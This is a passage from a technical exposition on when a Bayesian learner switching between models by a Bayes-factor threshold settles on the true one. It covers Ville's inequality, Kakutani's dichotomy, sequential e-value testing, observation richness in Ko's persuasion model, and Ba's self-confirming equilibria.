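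Adding up the probabilities for each toss gives a loose bound, because a run of bad luck that puts the fair coin ahead at one toss usually keeps it ahead for several, and the sum counts each of them. Ville's inequality avoids this overcounting. Given the ratio B_N at toss N, the probability that the fair coin is ahead then or later is at most min(B_N, 1). Since min(x, 1) ≤ √x for any x ≥ 0, the overall probability is at most the mean of √B_N, which is ρᴺ. This bound no longer has the divisor 1 − ρ, and it drops below 1 per cent at toss 133.

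For the coin, the binomial distribution gives an even tighter bound. In 100 tosses, the fair coin is ahead with probability 0.0052, and the runs in which it is behind contribute 0.0033 to the mean of the ratio. The sum is 0.0085, so the learner has made its last switch by toss 100 with probability above 99 per cent. The bound of 231 is correct, but it is more than twice as long as the learner needs to wait.

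Under this rule, the learner starts on the true model and leaves it exactly when a tail comes up while the ratio is above one half and no greater than 1. Summing binomial probabilities shows that the ratio is in this range before about 5.8 tosses on average, and a quarter of those tosses are tails. The learner therefore leaves the bent coin about 1.5 times on average and returns as often.

### Why the last switch looks like any other

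A learner that has just made its last switch cannot know it, because whether a switch is the last depends on all the tosses still to come. With a threshold of 10 and a ratio just under 1/10, seven or eight tails in a row would make the learner switch back to the fair coin, and such a run remains possible after any finite number of tosses.

The setup for sequential tests in Wren (2025), *A Note on Inferential Decisions, Errors and Path-Dependence*, isolates the reason. Both models there allow the same finite records, but they are mutually singular on infinite sequences, which means that some set of infinite sequences has probability one under the first model and zero under the second. The two coins fit this description, since the complete sequence would identify the true coin with probability one, while every finite part of it is possible under both.

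The learner's own estimate of its chances is also worse than an onlooker's. Suppose it began with even odds, and the ratio has just fallen to 1/10, so that it now gives P a probability of 10/11. If P is true, it will return to Q with probability at most 1/100. If Q is true, it will certainly return, because the evidence for Q will in time overwhelm everything else. By its own reckoning, then, the chance of switching back is at most

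(10/11) × (1/100) + (1/11) × 1 = 1/10.

An onlooker who knows that P is true assigns it a probability of one in a hundred. The learner's probability differs mostly because the learner is still unsure which model is true.

Repeated reversals are unlikely even under the learner's own probabilities, since k further returns to Q have probability at most 1/10ᵏ. *Bounding changes in probability over time* (Davis, 2013) gives the exact maximum probability that a reasoner's belief in a proposition swings between low and high a given number of times, again without assuming that the observations are independent. Leike and Hutter derive a weaker version of this result from Dubins' inequality in a few lines.

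The one exception is a learner that gives up the all-white model because it has drawn a red ball, since it knows that it will never go back.

### What a high threshold costs

A high threshold makes false departures rare, but it also delays a learner that starts on the false model. That learner must wait until the ratio falls below 1/α, so the log ratio has to fall by log α nats, at an average of D(P‖Q) per toss. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves under moment conditions that the average wait is log α divided by D(P‖Q), plus an error that grows no faster than the square root of log α.

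For the bent coin, the error is at most about three tosses, because a single head can take the log ratio no more than log 1.5 past the level. The table lists the wait alongside the bounds on departures.

| Threshold α | Departures, starting on P | Departures, starting on Q | Average wait to leave Q (tosses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 0.667 | at most 0.333 | 5.3 to 8.4 |
| 5 | at most 0.208 | at most 0.042 | 12.3 to 15.4 |
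| 10 | at most 0.101 | at most 0.010 | 17.6 to 20.7 |
| 20 | at most 0.050 | at most 0.003 | 22.9 to 26.0 |
| 100 | at most 0.010 | at most 0.0001 | 35.2 to 38.3 |

Raising α from 10 to 100 cuts the bound for a start on P to a tenth and doubles the wait. Since the wait grows only with the logarithm of α, protection against departures takes fairly few observations when each one is very informative. If the two coins were harder to tell apart, the wait would be much longer, with the same bounds on departures.

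A high threshold also prolongs each mistake. After a learner wrongly leaves P, its ratio must fall from above α to below 1/α before it returns, which takes 35 to 44 tosses on average for α = 10. Since such mistakes are rare, a learner that starts on P spends at most 4.4 tosses on the false model on average, while one that starts on Q spends up to about 21. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* calls lower stickiness a "double-edged sword" for the same reason: it makes both false and correct models easier to abandon.

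A cleverer rule would not avoid the delay. A learner that holds Q and wants to leave it wrongly with probability at most 1/α is running a sequential test of Q. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves a lower bound for every test that keeps to a given error probability and almost surely rejects a false hypothesis in the end. As the permitted error shrinks, the number of observations is at least about log(1/error) divided by the divergence. With an error of 1/α, this is log α/D(P‖Q), the same number the threshold rule takes.

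### The same bound in sequential testing

Statisticians now use Ville's inequality mainly to test a hypothesis while the data are still coming in. An ordinary p-value assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and its error guarantee fails if the analyst keeps looking and stops when the result is favourable. An analyst who rejects the hypothesis once the likelihood ratio against it reaches 20 will reject a true hypothesis with probability at most 5 per cent, however often they look. The ratio is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 whenever the analyst stops. Polson and colleagues give A/B tests and the monitoring of a deployed classifier as applications. For the classifier, the bound limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm about its calibration.

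The exact version of the inequality lets an analyst avoid some of the delay. In one example, de la Peña and colleagues test whether waiting times follow an exponential distribution with rate 1 or rate 0.8. Because of overshoot, a threshold of 20 gives a false rejection probability of 4 per cent, while a threshold of 16 gives exactly 5 per cent. If the rate is 0.8, lowering the threshold to 16 reduces the average number of observations from 120.9 to 112.5.

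An analyst who commits to a final sample size can use a still lower threshold. For a fair coin tested against one with heads at 0.6 over 150 tosses, a threshold of 13.15 keeps the false rejection probability just under 5 per cent and raises the chance of detecting the biased coin from 64 to 71 per cent. This guarantee holds only through toss 150. A learner that will keep observing indefinitely needs a threshold that works for any number of tosses, and de la Peña and colleagues show how to verify one with a finite calculation. The probability of ever reaching a threshold c is at least the probability of reaching it by toss N, and exceeds it by at most the remainder at N divided by c. For a likelihood ratio, this remainder is the probability, under the rival model, of not having reached c by toss N, so the two bounds converge as N grows if the test would eventually detect the rival.

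## Checking that the observations are rich enough

The results for the bent coin depend on the learner recording every toss and on each toss being as informative as the last. If a learner records only part of what happens, or compares models whose predictions grow closer over time, the Bayes factor can settle at a positive value even though one of the models is true. A claim of convergence therefore requires observation richness, which means that the models disagree about what the learner observes and that these disagreements add up without limit.

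### Comparing the models on the learner's own record

Two models can describe very different worlds and still give the same probability to everything the learner might record. The Bayes factor then stays at 1 however much the learner observes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if they give different probabilities to some outcome of a possible observation.

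The persuasion model in Ko shows how much can depend on what is recorded. In each period, a state, such as whether a product is good or bad, is drawn at random with probabilities that everyone knows. A sender has announced a rule that sets the probability of each signal in each state, and cannot change it. A receiver sees the signal, chooses an action and gets a payoff that may depend on the state. Each receiver acts only once, but can see all earlier signals, actions and payoffs.

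The receivers suspect that the signals are worthless. They compare the sender's rule, which is the true model, with an alternative in which each signal has the same overall frequency but doesn't depend on the state. Ko matches the frequencies because receivers can count signals but can't check how the sender produces them. Before each period's signal arrives, the receivers use the whole history to compute the Bayes factor of the alternative against the sender's rule. They start with the sender's rule and then switch models according to the threshold rule.

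Suppose there are two equally likely states and the signal matches the state 80 per cent of the time. There are four possible pairs of signal and state.

| Pair | Probability under the sender's rule | Probability under the alternative | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two matching pairs | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Each of the two mismatched pairs | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The log ratio falls by 0.470 with probability 0.8 and rises by 0.916 with probability 0.2, so it falls by 0.193 nats per pair on average. A receiver who starts on the alternative with a threshold of 10 adopts the true rule after 12 to 14 pairs on average.

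If the record omits the states, the ratio never changes, even after a million signals, because each signal has probability one half under both models and so every factor is 1. A record of only the states is just as uninformative, because both models give the states the same probabilities. The models differ only in how they relate signals to states, so the learner needs to see which signal came with which state.

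According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, splitting an outcome into finer outcomes with different likelihood ratios always raises the expected information, so merging them lowers it. A record of signals alone merges a matching pair with a mismatched one, which here reduces the information from 0.193 nats to zero. So if the learner keeps only a summary, checking that the models disagree about the full data is not enough.

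When two models assign the same probability to every record, more data of the same kind won't help the learner tell them apart. The posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds, so the learner favours the true model only if its prior already did. For example, a receiver who sees only signals will keep favouring whichever rule it favoured at the start, whether or not that is the rule the sender uses.

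### What follows for the sender

In Ko's model, receivers can sometimes work out the state from their payoff. Ko calls an action revealing if its payoff differs between states. A non-revealing action adds only a signal to the record and does not change the ratio. If every action is revealing, the record consists of independent pairs of signal and state, and Ko proves convergence with the strong law of large numbers, as in the proof for repeated tosses.

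The proof needs the sender's rule to be informative, a condition Ko doesn't state. Ko uses Jensen's inequality to argue that the average log factor is strictly negative. But if the signals don't depend on the state, the sender's rule and the alternative are the same model, so the ratio stays at 1 instead of going to zero. The lemma's conclusion still holds, because the receivers never leave the sender's rule. At the other extreme, if there are two equally likely states and the signal always matches the actual one, every pair halves the ratio and the receivers never switch.

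Ko uses the lemma to show that a patient sender does not need to be precise. Suppose that 30 per cent of a seller's products are good, and that a buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 on a bad one. In a single round, the seller's best test passes every good product and three in seven of the bad ones. Half of the products that pass are good, which is just enough to persuade buyers, so the seller sells 60 per cent of the products. With a fully accurate test, the seller would sell only 30 per cent.

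Over many rounds, a run of bad products that passed this vague test may convince buyers that the test is worthless. Ko proves that if every action is revealing and the sender is patient enough, the best one-round rule still does at least as well as any given inferior rule. Buyers may abandon the test for a while, but they eventually return for good, and the later sales outweigh the early losses. How patient the sender must be depends on the inferior rule used for comparison.

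If the quality of every product, sold or unsold, became public, the vague test would give buyers 0.195 nats per product, slightly more than the signal that is right 80 per cent of the time would. In Ko's version of the example, buyers learn the quality only of the products they buy, so their choices determine what they observe.

### Kakutani's dichotomy

Two models can disagree at every observation and still be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the false model gives heads a probability of 0.5 at every toss, while the true probability at toss n is 0.5 + 0.4/n. The true probabilities (0.9, 0.7, 0.63, 0.6 and so on) never reach 0.5, but the learner gets less and less information from each toss.

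A theorem that Kakutani published in 1948 tells us when such a sequence is informative enough. Let the observations be independent under both models, and let ρₙ be the Hellinger affinity between the two distributions of the nth observation. Suppose also that neither model rules out an outcome that the other allows. The product ρ₁ρ₂…ρₙ can only fall or stay level as n grows, so it has a limit. The theorem says:

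- If the product goes to zero, Bₙ goes to zero almost surely under P.
- If the product has a positive limit, Bₙ almost surely converges to a positive number under P.

This is a dichotomy because there is no middle case. For example, the ratio can't go to zero with probability 60 per cent.

The proof starts from the mean of √Bₙ, which is ρ₁ρ₂…ρₙ because the observations are independent. If this product goes to zero, Doob's theorem and Fatou's lemma show that the limit of Bₙ is zero, just as they do for identical tosses. The other proof for identical tosses, which uses Markov's inequality and the Borel-Cantelli lemma, may fail here because the products may shrink too slowly to have a finite sum over n.

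For the other half, take two times n < m and compare the square roots of the ratio:

E[(√Bₘ − √Bₙ)²] = E[Bₘ] + E[Bₙ] − 2E[√(BₘBₙ)] = 2 − 2ρₙ₊₁…ρₘ.

The last step is to write √(BₘBₙ) as Bₙ × √(Bₘ/Bₙ). The first factor has mean 1 and is independent of the second, which involves only later observations. If the full product is positive, the product of its terms after n goes to 1 as n grows, so the difference above goes to zero. The square roots therefore converge in mean square, and the limit of Bₙ also has mean 1. Gubinelli gets the same result by showing that the highest value the ratio reaches has a finite mean.

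A limit with mean 1 must be positive with some probability, and Kolmogorov's zero-one law shows that this probability is 1. Under this law, an event that doesn't depend on any finite number of independent observations has probability 0 or 1. Changing the first thousand observations only multiplies all later ratios by a positive constant, so it can't affect whether the limit is zero. The limit is therefore zero with probability 0 or 1, and the probability can't be 1 because the mean would then be 0. LePage and Mandrekar (1972) derive the dichotomy this way in *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomies from Zero-One Laws*. They use a different zero-one law to obtain the same dichotomy for Gaussian processes, whose observations can depend on one another.

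### Two coins whose bias fades

A sum is often easier to work with than a product. If every affinity is positive, the product has a positive limit exactly when the sum of 1 − ρₙ is finite. For a coin with a heads probability of 0.5 + δ, compared with a fair coin, 1 − ρ is about δ²/2 when δ is small. The learner therefore succeeds if the sum of δ² over all tosses is infinite.

The squared gaps have a finite sum when the gaps are 0.4/n, because the squares are 0.16/n², but an infinite sum when the gaps are 0.4/√n, because the squares are 0.16/n. Gubinelli leaves the more general case, with gaps proportional to n⁻ᵃ, as an exercise. The learner succeeds if a is 1/2 or less and fails if a is larger. The table compares both fading coins with the bent coin from earlier. In each case, the false model is a fair coin, and the evidence is the average fall in the log ratio.

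| True probability of heads at toss n | Evidence after 1,000 tosses (nats) | Evidence after 1,000,000 tosses (nats) | Product of affinities after 1,000 tosses | Product after 1,000,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 131 | 130,800 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 + 0.4/√n | 2.47 | 4.68 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 + 0.4/n | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The coin with gaps of 0.4/√n meets the condition, and the ratio goes to zero almost surely. But a million tosses provide only as much evidence on average as 36 tosses of the bent coin. The evidence grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, so we can infer very little from a guarantee of convergence about what the learner will know after any realistic amount of data.

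The coin with gaps of 0.4/n never provides more than 0.58 nats on average, and 0.37 of that comes from the first toss. Could a cleverer rule get more out of the sequence? For any rule that picks one of the models from the record, with even prior odds, the average probability of error is at least

½ × (1 − V), where V = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

and the sum runs over all possible records x. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives V ≤ √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the affinity of the whole record, which is the product of the separate affinities. For this coin, the product never falls below 0.848, so every rule has an error probability of at least 23 per cent, however long it waits. A learner that looked only at the first toss and chose P after heads and Q after tails would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. All the remaining tosses can lower this by at most 7 percentage points.

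A learner with a switching threshold may do even worse. If it starts on the fair-coin model with a threshold of 10, it switches only if the inverse ratio exceeds 10. Under the true model, the mean of the inverse ratio rises with each toss but never exceeds 2.44. By the stopping argument behind Ville's inequality, the probability that the inverse ratio ever reaches 10 is therefore at most 0.244. So the learner has a more than 75 per cent chance of staying on the false model forever.

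### Why the sum should use affinities

Adding up Kullback-Leibler divergences instead of affinities can show only that the ratio doesn't go to zero. It shows this when the total is finite, because −2 log ρ is never greater than the divergence. An infinite total doesn't prove that the ratio goes to zero.

Suppose that from the second observation onward, the true model gives an alarm a probability of 1/n² at observation n, while the false model says the alarm never sounds. The divergence is infinite at every observation because the false model excludes something that can happen. But the probability that the alarm never sounds is

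(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2.

The ratio drops to zero as soon as the alarm sounds, but if the alarm never sounds, the ratio rises towards 2 and the learner ends up favouring the false model. Each outcome has probability one half, even though the total divergence is infinite. The product of the affinities is a better warning sign, because it is 0.71 rather than zero.

This example also shows why the dichotomy requires that neither model rule out an outcome the other allows. Without this condition, a single observation can settle which model is true, and the zero-one law no longer applies because whether the limit is zero depends on the first alarm.

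### When observations depend on earlier ones

If the observations are dependent, each model can make a different prediction after every history. Let aₙ be the affinity between the two models' predictions for the nth observation, given everything observed before it. Unlike ρₙ, this number may itself depend on chance. Pukelsheim (1986), in *Predictable criteria for absolute continuity and singularity of two probability measures*, proves that along almost every sequence produced by the true model,

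Bₙ → 0 exactly when Σ (1 − aₙ) = ∞.

Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev proved an earlier version in 1977. Pukelsheim's version allows any root of the ratio of order greater than one in place of the square root, and also covers models that exclude some outcomes. The criterion is called predictable because each term of the sum is known before the corresponding observation arrives.

One direction of the proof works as it did for repeated tosses. Dividing √Bₙ by the product a₁a₂…aₙ gives a nonnegative martingale with a finite limit. If the sum of 1 − aₙ is infinite, the product goes to zero, so √Bₙ does too.

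The other direction is harder because a few very large changes in the log ratio could mask the effect of the rest. Pukelsheim first limits the size of each change, then uses a theorem about processes with bounded steps to show that the log ratio stays finite exactly where the sum of its predictable changes does.

The sum has to be infinite along almost every sequence, not just on average. For example, suppose the first toss is fair under both models. After heads, all later tosses come from the bent coin under P and from a fair coin under Q. After tails, they come from a fair coin under both. Averaged over sequences, the total information is infinite, but the learner identifies the true model only if the first toss is heads. After tails, the ratio stays at 1. So when observations are dependent, the probability that the learner identifies the true model can be strictly between 0 and 1.

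A more ordinary failure occurs when the device eventually stops working. Suppose a machine tosses the bent coin but has a 1 per cent chance of jamming before each toss, and both models agree on this chance. It will produce 99 tosses on average, which provide about 13 nats of evidence. That is usually plenty to favour the true model, but the ratio stops changing at a positive value when the machine jams, so the learner is not guaranteed to do so.

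No finite record can show that the sum is infinite, so a proof has to come from the structure of the models. The simplest way to prove it is to find a number c below 1 such that aₙ is at most c after every possible history. It is also enough for aₙ to be at most c at infinitely many observations along almost every sequence, even if those observations become increasingly rare.

### Individual sequences and merging predictions

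Vovk, in *On a Criterion of Randomness*, proves a version of the criterion for individual sequences. It concerns models whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and sequences that are random in the sense of Martin-Löf, which means that they pass every effective statistical test of the model. Take a sequence that is random with respect to P, and suppose that Q never gives probability zero to what has happened so far. The sequence is also random with respect to Q exactly when the sum of

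Σ (√P(x | past) − √Q(x | past))²

over all observations is finite. The quantity for a single observation is the squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions, which equals 2(1 − aₙ). It is therefore the same condition as before, but now it holds for every random sequence, with no exceptional set of probability zero. Vovk notes that the 1977 criterion follows from it when each observation has countably many possible outcomes.

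Vovk's proof also bounds the speed of convergence. On every sequence that is random with respect to P, the log ratio of P to Q is at least the sum of these squared distances, up to a constant. The upper bound uses a different distance, the sum of (Q(x) − P(x))²/Q(x). For the bent coin, the lower bound grows by 0.068 nats per toss and the upper bound by 0.25, while the log ratio itself grows by 0.131 on average.

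If the learner never finds out which model is true, the two models' predictions must merge. A finite sum means the squared distances go to zero, and Vovk proves that the probabilities the models give to the outcomes that occur also agree in the limit. In the example with gaps of 0.4/n, a learner stuck on the fair-coin model eventually gives almost the correct probabilities for the next toss.

However, the predictions merge only for what the learner observes. In Ko's model, someone who sees only the signals predicts them equally well under both rules. But if they believe the signals are worthless, they will ignore one that is right 80 per cent of the time.

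### Convergence and mutual singularity

The learner succeeds when Bₙ goes to zero almost surely under P. Pukelsheim, following a 1978 paper by Chatterji and Mandrekar, restates this as the equivalent condition that P and Q are mutually singular, meaning that some set of infinite sequences has probability one under P and zero under Q.

If Bₙ goes to zero with probability one under P, then P and Q are mutually singular. Let A be the set of sequences along which Bₙ goes to zero, so that A has probability one under P. Under Q, 1/Bₙ is a nonnegative martingale or supermartingale, so it almost surely stays bounded. But 1/Bₙ goes to infinity on A, so A has probability zero under Q.

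For the converse, let S be a set of sequences with probability one under P and zero under Q, and let L be the limit of Bₙ. By Fatou's lemma, the mean of L under P, with L replaced by zero outside a given set, is at most that set's probability under Q. For S, this mean is therefore zero. Since L is never negative and S contains almost every sequence under P, L is zero almost surely under P.

Mutual singularity is symmetric, so if the learner is sure to identify P when P is true, it is also sure to identify Q when Q is true. One proof therefore covers both cases, which is useful because the learner doesn't know which model is true. The speed of convergence may differ between the cases.

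If the models aren't mutually singular, no other method can succeed where the Bayes factor fails. A method that almost surely identified the true model eventually would settle on P for a set of sequences with probability one under P and zero under Q, so the models would be mutually singular. When the ratio converges to a positive value, the learner therefore needs better observations.

### A bound for a fixed number of observations

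These criteria describe infinite sequences. James Hawthorne, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic, gives what he calls the Likelihood Ratio Convergence Theorem, which applies to a fixed number of observations. The experiments must be independent under both models, but they needn't be identical, so one might be a coin toss and the next a blood test. If some results depend on one another, Hawthorne suggests grouping them and treating each group as a single experiment, which works as long as the groups are independent.

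The first part of the theorem covers experiments that can refute the false model outright. Suppose there are m experiments, each with probability at least δ of producing an outcome that the false model excludes. The ratio is then zero by the end with probability at least

1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ.

With 19 such experiments and δ = 0.1, this is 0.865. Hawthorne's example compares a theory on which protons very occasionally decay with a rival on which they never do. If the first theory is true, a detector that watches enough protons for long enough will almost surely see a decay. The alarm example doesn't meet this condition, because the probability of an alarm goes to zero and so eventually falls below any fixed δ.

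The second part covers experiments in which the false model allows every outcome that the true one allows. It also requires a number γ, smaller than 1/e² (about 0.135), such that no possible outcome multiplies the ratio by less than γ. Let D̄ be the average Kullback-Leibler divergence per experiment in bits, and choose a target ε below 1. If nD̄ is greater than log₂(1/ε), then

P(Bₙ < ε) > 1 − (1/n) × (log₂ γ)² / (D̄ − log₂(1/ε)/n)².

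For the bent coin, D̄ is 0.189 bits and the smallest factor is 2/3, so γ = 1/8 is allowed. Take n = 1,000 and a target of 1/1,024, which is 10 bits. The bound is then

1 − 9 / (1,000 × 0.1787²) = 0.718.

The theorem guarantees only a 72 per cent chance that a thousand tosses will favour the true model by more than 1,024 to 1, but the actual chance is extremely close to 1. The table compares several bounds on the probability of falling short of that ratio.

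| Method | Probability of missing the target |
|---|---|
| Hawthorne's theorem, γ = 1/8 | at most 0.282 |
| Hawthorne's theorem, best permitted γ | at most 0.261 |
| Hawthorne's version with the actual variance | at most 0.015 |
| Square-root bound, ρⁿ/√ε | at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Exact binomial calculation | about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of the Probabilistic Refutation Theorem* shows why the bound is loose. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity strays far from its mean using only its variance. The resulting bound on the probability of missing the target shrinks roughly like 1/n, while the true probability falls exponentially. The published theorem loosens the bound further by replacing the variance, which is 0.47 for the coin, with (log₂ γ)², which is 9. Hawthorne himself calls the result "overly cautious".

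The difference matters when planning an experiment. Hawthorne's theorem with γ = 1/8 guarantees a 99 per cent chance of reaching the target only after about 25,400 tosses, while the square-root bound guarantees it after 233. The square-root bound also works for experiments of different kinds, with ρ₁ρ₂…ρₙ in place of ρⁿ, and it needs neither γ nor the condition on excluded outcomes. If the affinities are easy to calculate, there is little reason to use Hawthorne's bound.

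Hawthorne's theorem can also fail to show convergence when later observations carry less and less information. The bound with γ improves only if the total information nD̄ grows faster than √n. For the coin with gaps of 0.4/√n, the total grows only like log n, so this bound doesn't show convergence, even though the ratio almost surely goes to zero. The version with the actual variance does show it, because the variance of each toss shrinks along with its information, but its bound on the probability of missing the target falls only like 1/log n.

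A bound of order 1/n also doesn't prove on its own that the learner settles, because the sum of 1/n is infinite and so the Borel-Cantelli lemma doesn't apply. But by Doob's theorem the ratio Bₙ almost surely has a limit, and that limit must be zero if the probability that Bₙ exceeds ε goes to zero for every ε > 0. So if Hawthorne's conditions hold, with D̄ staying above a fixed positive number, the learner almost surely settles on the true model.

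## When the learner's own choices decide what it observes

The learner's beliefs don't affect how the bent coin lands. Often, though, a learner acts on its current model, and its actions determine what it observes. It can then settle on the false model because that model recommends actions that never produce evidence against it. In that case, the learner's own decisions stop the ratio from changing, just as a jammed machine or a fading bias does.

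### A safe option and a risky one

In each round, a learner chooses between two options, each of which either succeeds or fails. The safe option succeeds half the time under both models. The risky option succeeds with probability 0.6 under the true model, P, and 0.3 under the false model, Q. The learner wants as many successes as possible, so it takes the risky option while it holds P and the safe option while it holds Q. Its switching threshold is 3.

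| Option and result | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Safe, failure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Risky, success | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Risky, failure | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.75 |

A learner that starts on P tries the risky option. If the first two attempts fail, the ratio is 1.75² = 3.0625, just above the threshold, so the learner switches to Q and takes the safe option. Every factor from then on is 1, so the ratio stays at 3.0625. The learner never returns to P, because that would require the ratio to fall below 1/3.

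The first two attempts fail with probability 0.4² = 0.16. Other sequences, such as one success followed by four failures, also end in a switch, so the chance of permanently abandoning the true model is above 0.16. By Ville's inequality, this chance is at most 1/3. Adding the probabilities of all sequences that cross the threshold gives about 0.29.

A learner that starts on Q does worse. It takes the safe option in every round, so the ratio stays at 1. If a fair coin decides which model it starts with, the learner ends up on the false model with probability 0.64.

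A higher threshold helps only the learner that starts on P. With a threshold of 10, that learner's chance of leaving P is at most 0.1, but a learner that starts on Q still never learns anything.

The problem can also arise without the threshold rule, for a learner that averages the two models instead of picking one. If it gives P probability p, it expects the risky option to succeed with probability 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p), which is above 0.5 only if p is above 2/3. A learner that starts with even odds and considers only the next round therefore takes the safe option, learns nothing and makes the same choice again.

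### The ratio converges whatever the learner does

The learner's choices don't break the martingale property. The probability of a record of actions and outcomes is a product of two kinds of terms, the probability of each action given the past and the probability of each outcome given the action. The first kind is the same under both models, because the learner chooses in the same way whichever model is true. Those terms cancel, which leaves

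Bₙ = product over t of Q(yₜ | aₜ) / P(yₜ | aₜ),

where aₜ is the action and yₜ the outcome in round t. Whichever action the learner takes, the next factor has mean 1 under P, as it did for the coin. The ratio is therefore a martingale under P for any way of choosing actions from the past, and it almost surely converges. Ba proves a version of this lemma in which the correct model has unknown parameters. The ratio is then a martingale under the average of that model's predictions, weighted by the prior. Since the prior gives the true parameter positive probability, any event with probability zero under the average also has probability zero under the truth. Convergence under the average therefore implies convergence under the truth.

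The lemma doesn't establish where the ratio converges. For the two options, we can use the criterion for dependent observations, which sums 1 minus the Hellinger affinity of the models' predictions. The affinity is 0.953 for the risky option and 1 for the safe one, so only risky attempts add to the sum, by 0.047 each. The ratio therefore goes to zero exactly when the learner takes the risky option infinitely often.

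### Models that confirm themselves

The economist Ba, whose threshold rule the learner follows, developed a general theory of this problem, revised it several times from 2021, and published it in 2026. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews the wider literature on learning from data that depend on the agent's actions.

In each period, Ba's agent chooses from a finite set of actions, sees an outcome and receives a payoff. A model gives the distribution of the outcome for each action, and may have finitely many parameter values with a prior over them. The agent starts with one model, compares it with a single rival and takes the action that is best under its current model and beliefs. As before, a model persists if the agent settles on it with positive probability.

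The central concept is the self-confirming equilibrium, which *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* traces to work by Battigalli in 1987 and by Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. It consists of a way of acting and a belief that satisfy two conditions:

- Every action the agent takes is optimal given the belief.
- For every action the agent takes, the belief predicts the true distribution of outcomes.

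The belief may be completely wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. Under Q, always taking the safe option is a self-confirming equilibrium, since Q ranks that option first and correctly predicts that it succeeds half the time. Q is wrong only about the risky option. In a classic case, a monopolist cannot tell from its sales which demand curve is right, because the candidate curves agree at its current price. It would have to charge a different price to find out. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) credits this example to a 1984 paper by McLennan.

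A self-confirming equilibrium keeps an agent from abandoning a model only if the agent can stay in that equilibrium. Ba therefore asks how an agent who never considered any other model would behave. The equilibrium is "p-absorbing" if, from some prior, there is a positive probability that this agent eventually takes only the equilibrium's actions.

Ba's *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025) gives an equilibrium that fails this test. The agent chooses action 1 or 3, and its payoff is the absolute value of the outcome. The outcome is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1 whatever the action, but the agent's model puts the mean at ω minus the action, where ω is 1, 2 or 3. Action 1 with the belief ω = 2 is self-confirming. Under action 1, however, ω = 1 and ω = 3 predict means of 0 and 2, which are equally far from the true mean. The log of their probability ratio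 is therefore a random walk, which crosses zero infinitely often. Whenever ω = 1 is more probable than ω = 3, the agent prefers action 3, so it keeps leaving the equilibrium.

### Which models can survive every rival

Ba's main theorem is that a model can persist against every possible rival, including the true one, under some prior over its parameters if and only if it has a p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium. This condition is the same for every switching threshold above 1.

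To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that the rival is the true model and that the agent nevertheless settles on its own model. The ratio of the true model to the agent's model then converges to a value no higher than α. If the agent kept taking actions whose outcomes its model mispredicts, evidence against that model would accumulate and the ratio would go to infinity. So from some time on, the agent takes only actions whose outcomes its model predicts correctly. Those actions are also optimal under its model, so the agent has reached a self-confirming equilibrium.

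The other direction needs an agent that starts close to the equilibrium. Along a run that stays in the equilibrium forever, the probability of staying, given the history so far, approaches 1. Ba can therefore take the beliefs from late in such a run as a new prior, which makes the probability of staying, γ, as close to 1 as necessary. While the agent stays, its model predicts almost as well as the truth, so the ratio of any rival to its model is close to the ratio of that rival to the truth. By Ville's inequality, that ratio ever reaches α with probability at most 1/α. If γ is above 1/α by a large enough margin to cover the approximation, the agent has a positive chance of never switching at all. (The 2022 version asks for γ above 1 − 1/α, which isn't enough when α is below 2. This doesn't affect the theorem, because γ can be as close to 1 as the proof requires.)

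A rival with only slightly different predictions can overtake a model that fails the condition. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* constructs such a rival by mixing a small share of the true distribution into the model's predictions. Because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is convex, the mixture is closer to the truth for every action where the model is wrong. Unless the agent reaches a self-confirming equilibrium, the mixture eventually overtakes the model.

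### Entrenched priors

Whether a model survives from a given prior depends on how much probability that prior puts on the parameter values that support an equilibrium. Suppose there is only one action, and it succeeds half the time. The agent's model says that the success rate is 0.5 if the agent is lucky and 0.3 if not, with prior probability π on being lucky. The rival says simply that the rate is 0.5. After t rounds with S successes and F failures, the ratio of the rival to the agent's model is

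0.5ᵗ / (π × 0.5ᵗ + (1 − π) × 0.3ˢ × 0.7ᶠ).

The Bayes factor in favor of the rival cannot exceed 1/π, and it converges to 1/π as the data rule out bad luck. With a threshold of 3, an agent with π = 1/2 never switches, while one with π = 1/4 almost surely ends up with the rival. The agent's model contains the truth in both cases, but the second agent abandons it because the prior gave too much weight to a wrong value.

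The later versions of Ba's theory generalise this to models with many actions. A model persists against every rival from a given prior exactly when it has a p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium and the prior assigns a total probability of at least 1/α to the parameter values that support such equilibria. The 2022 version proved only that this much prior probability is necessary.

The result requires that the model has no "traps". Different parameter values must make different predictions under every action, and at each p-absorbing equilibrium the agent must consider every action outside it strictly worse. A false model without free parameters, such as Q, puts all its prior probability on its only value, so it meets the condition at every threshold above 1, while a correct model with a diffuse prior may not.

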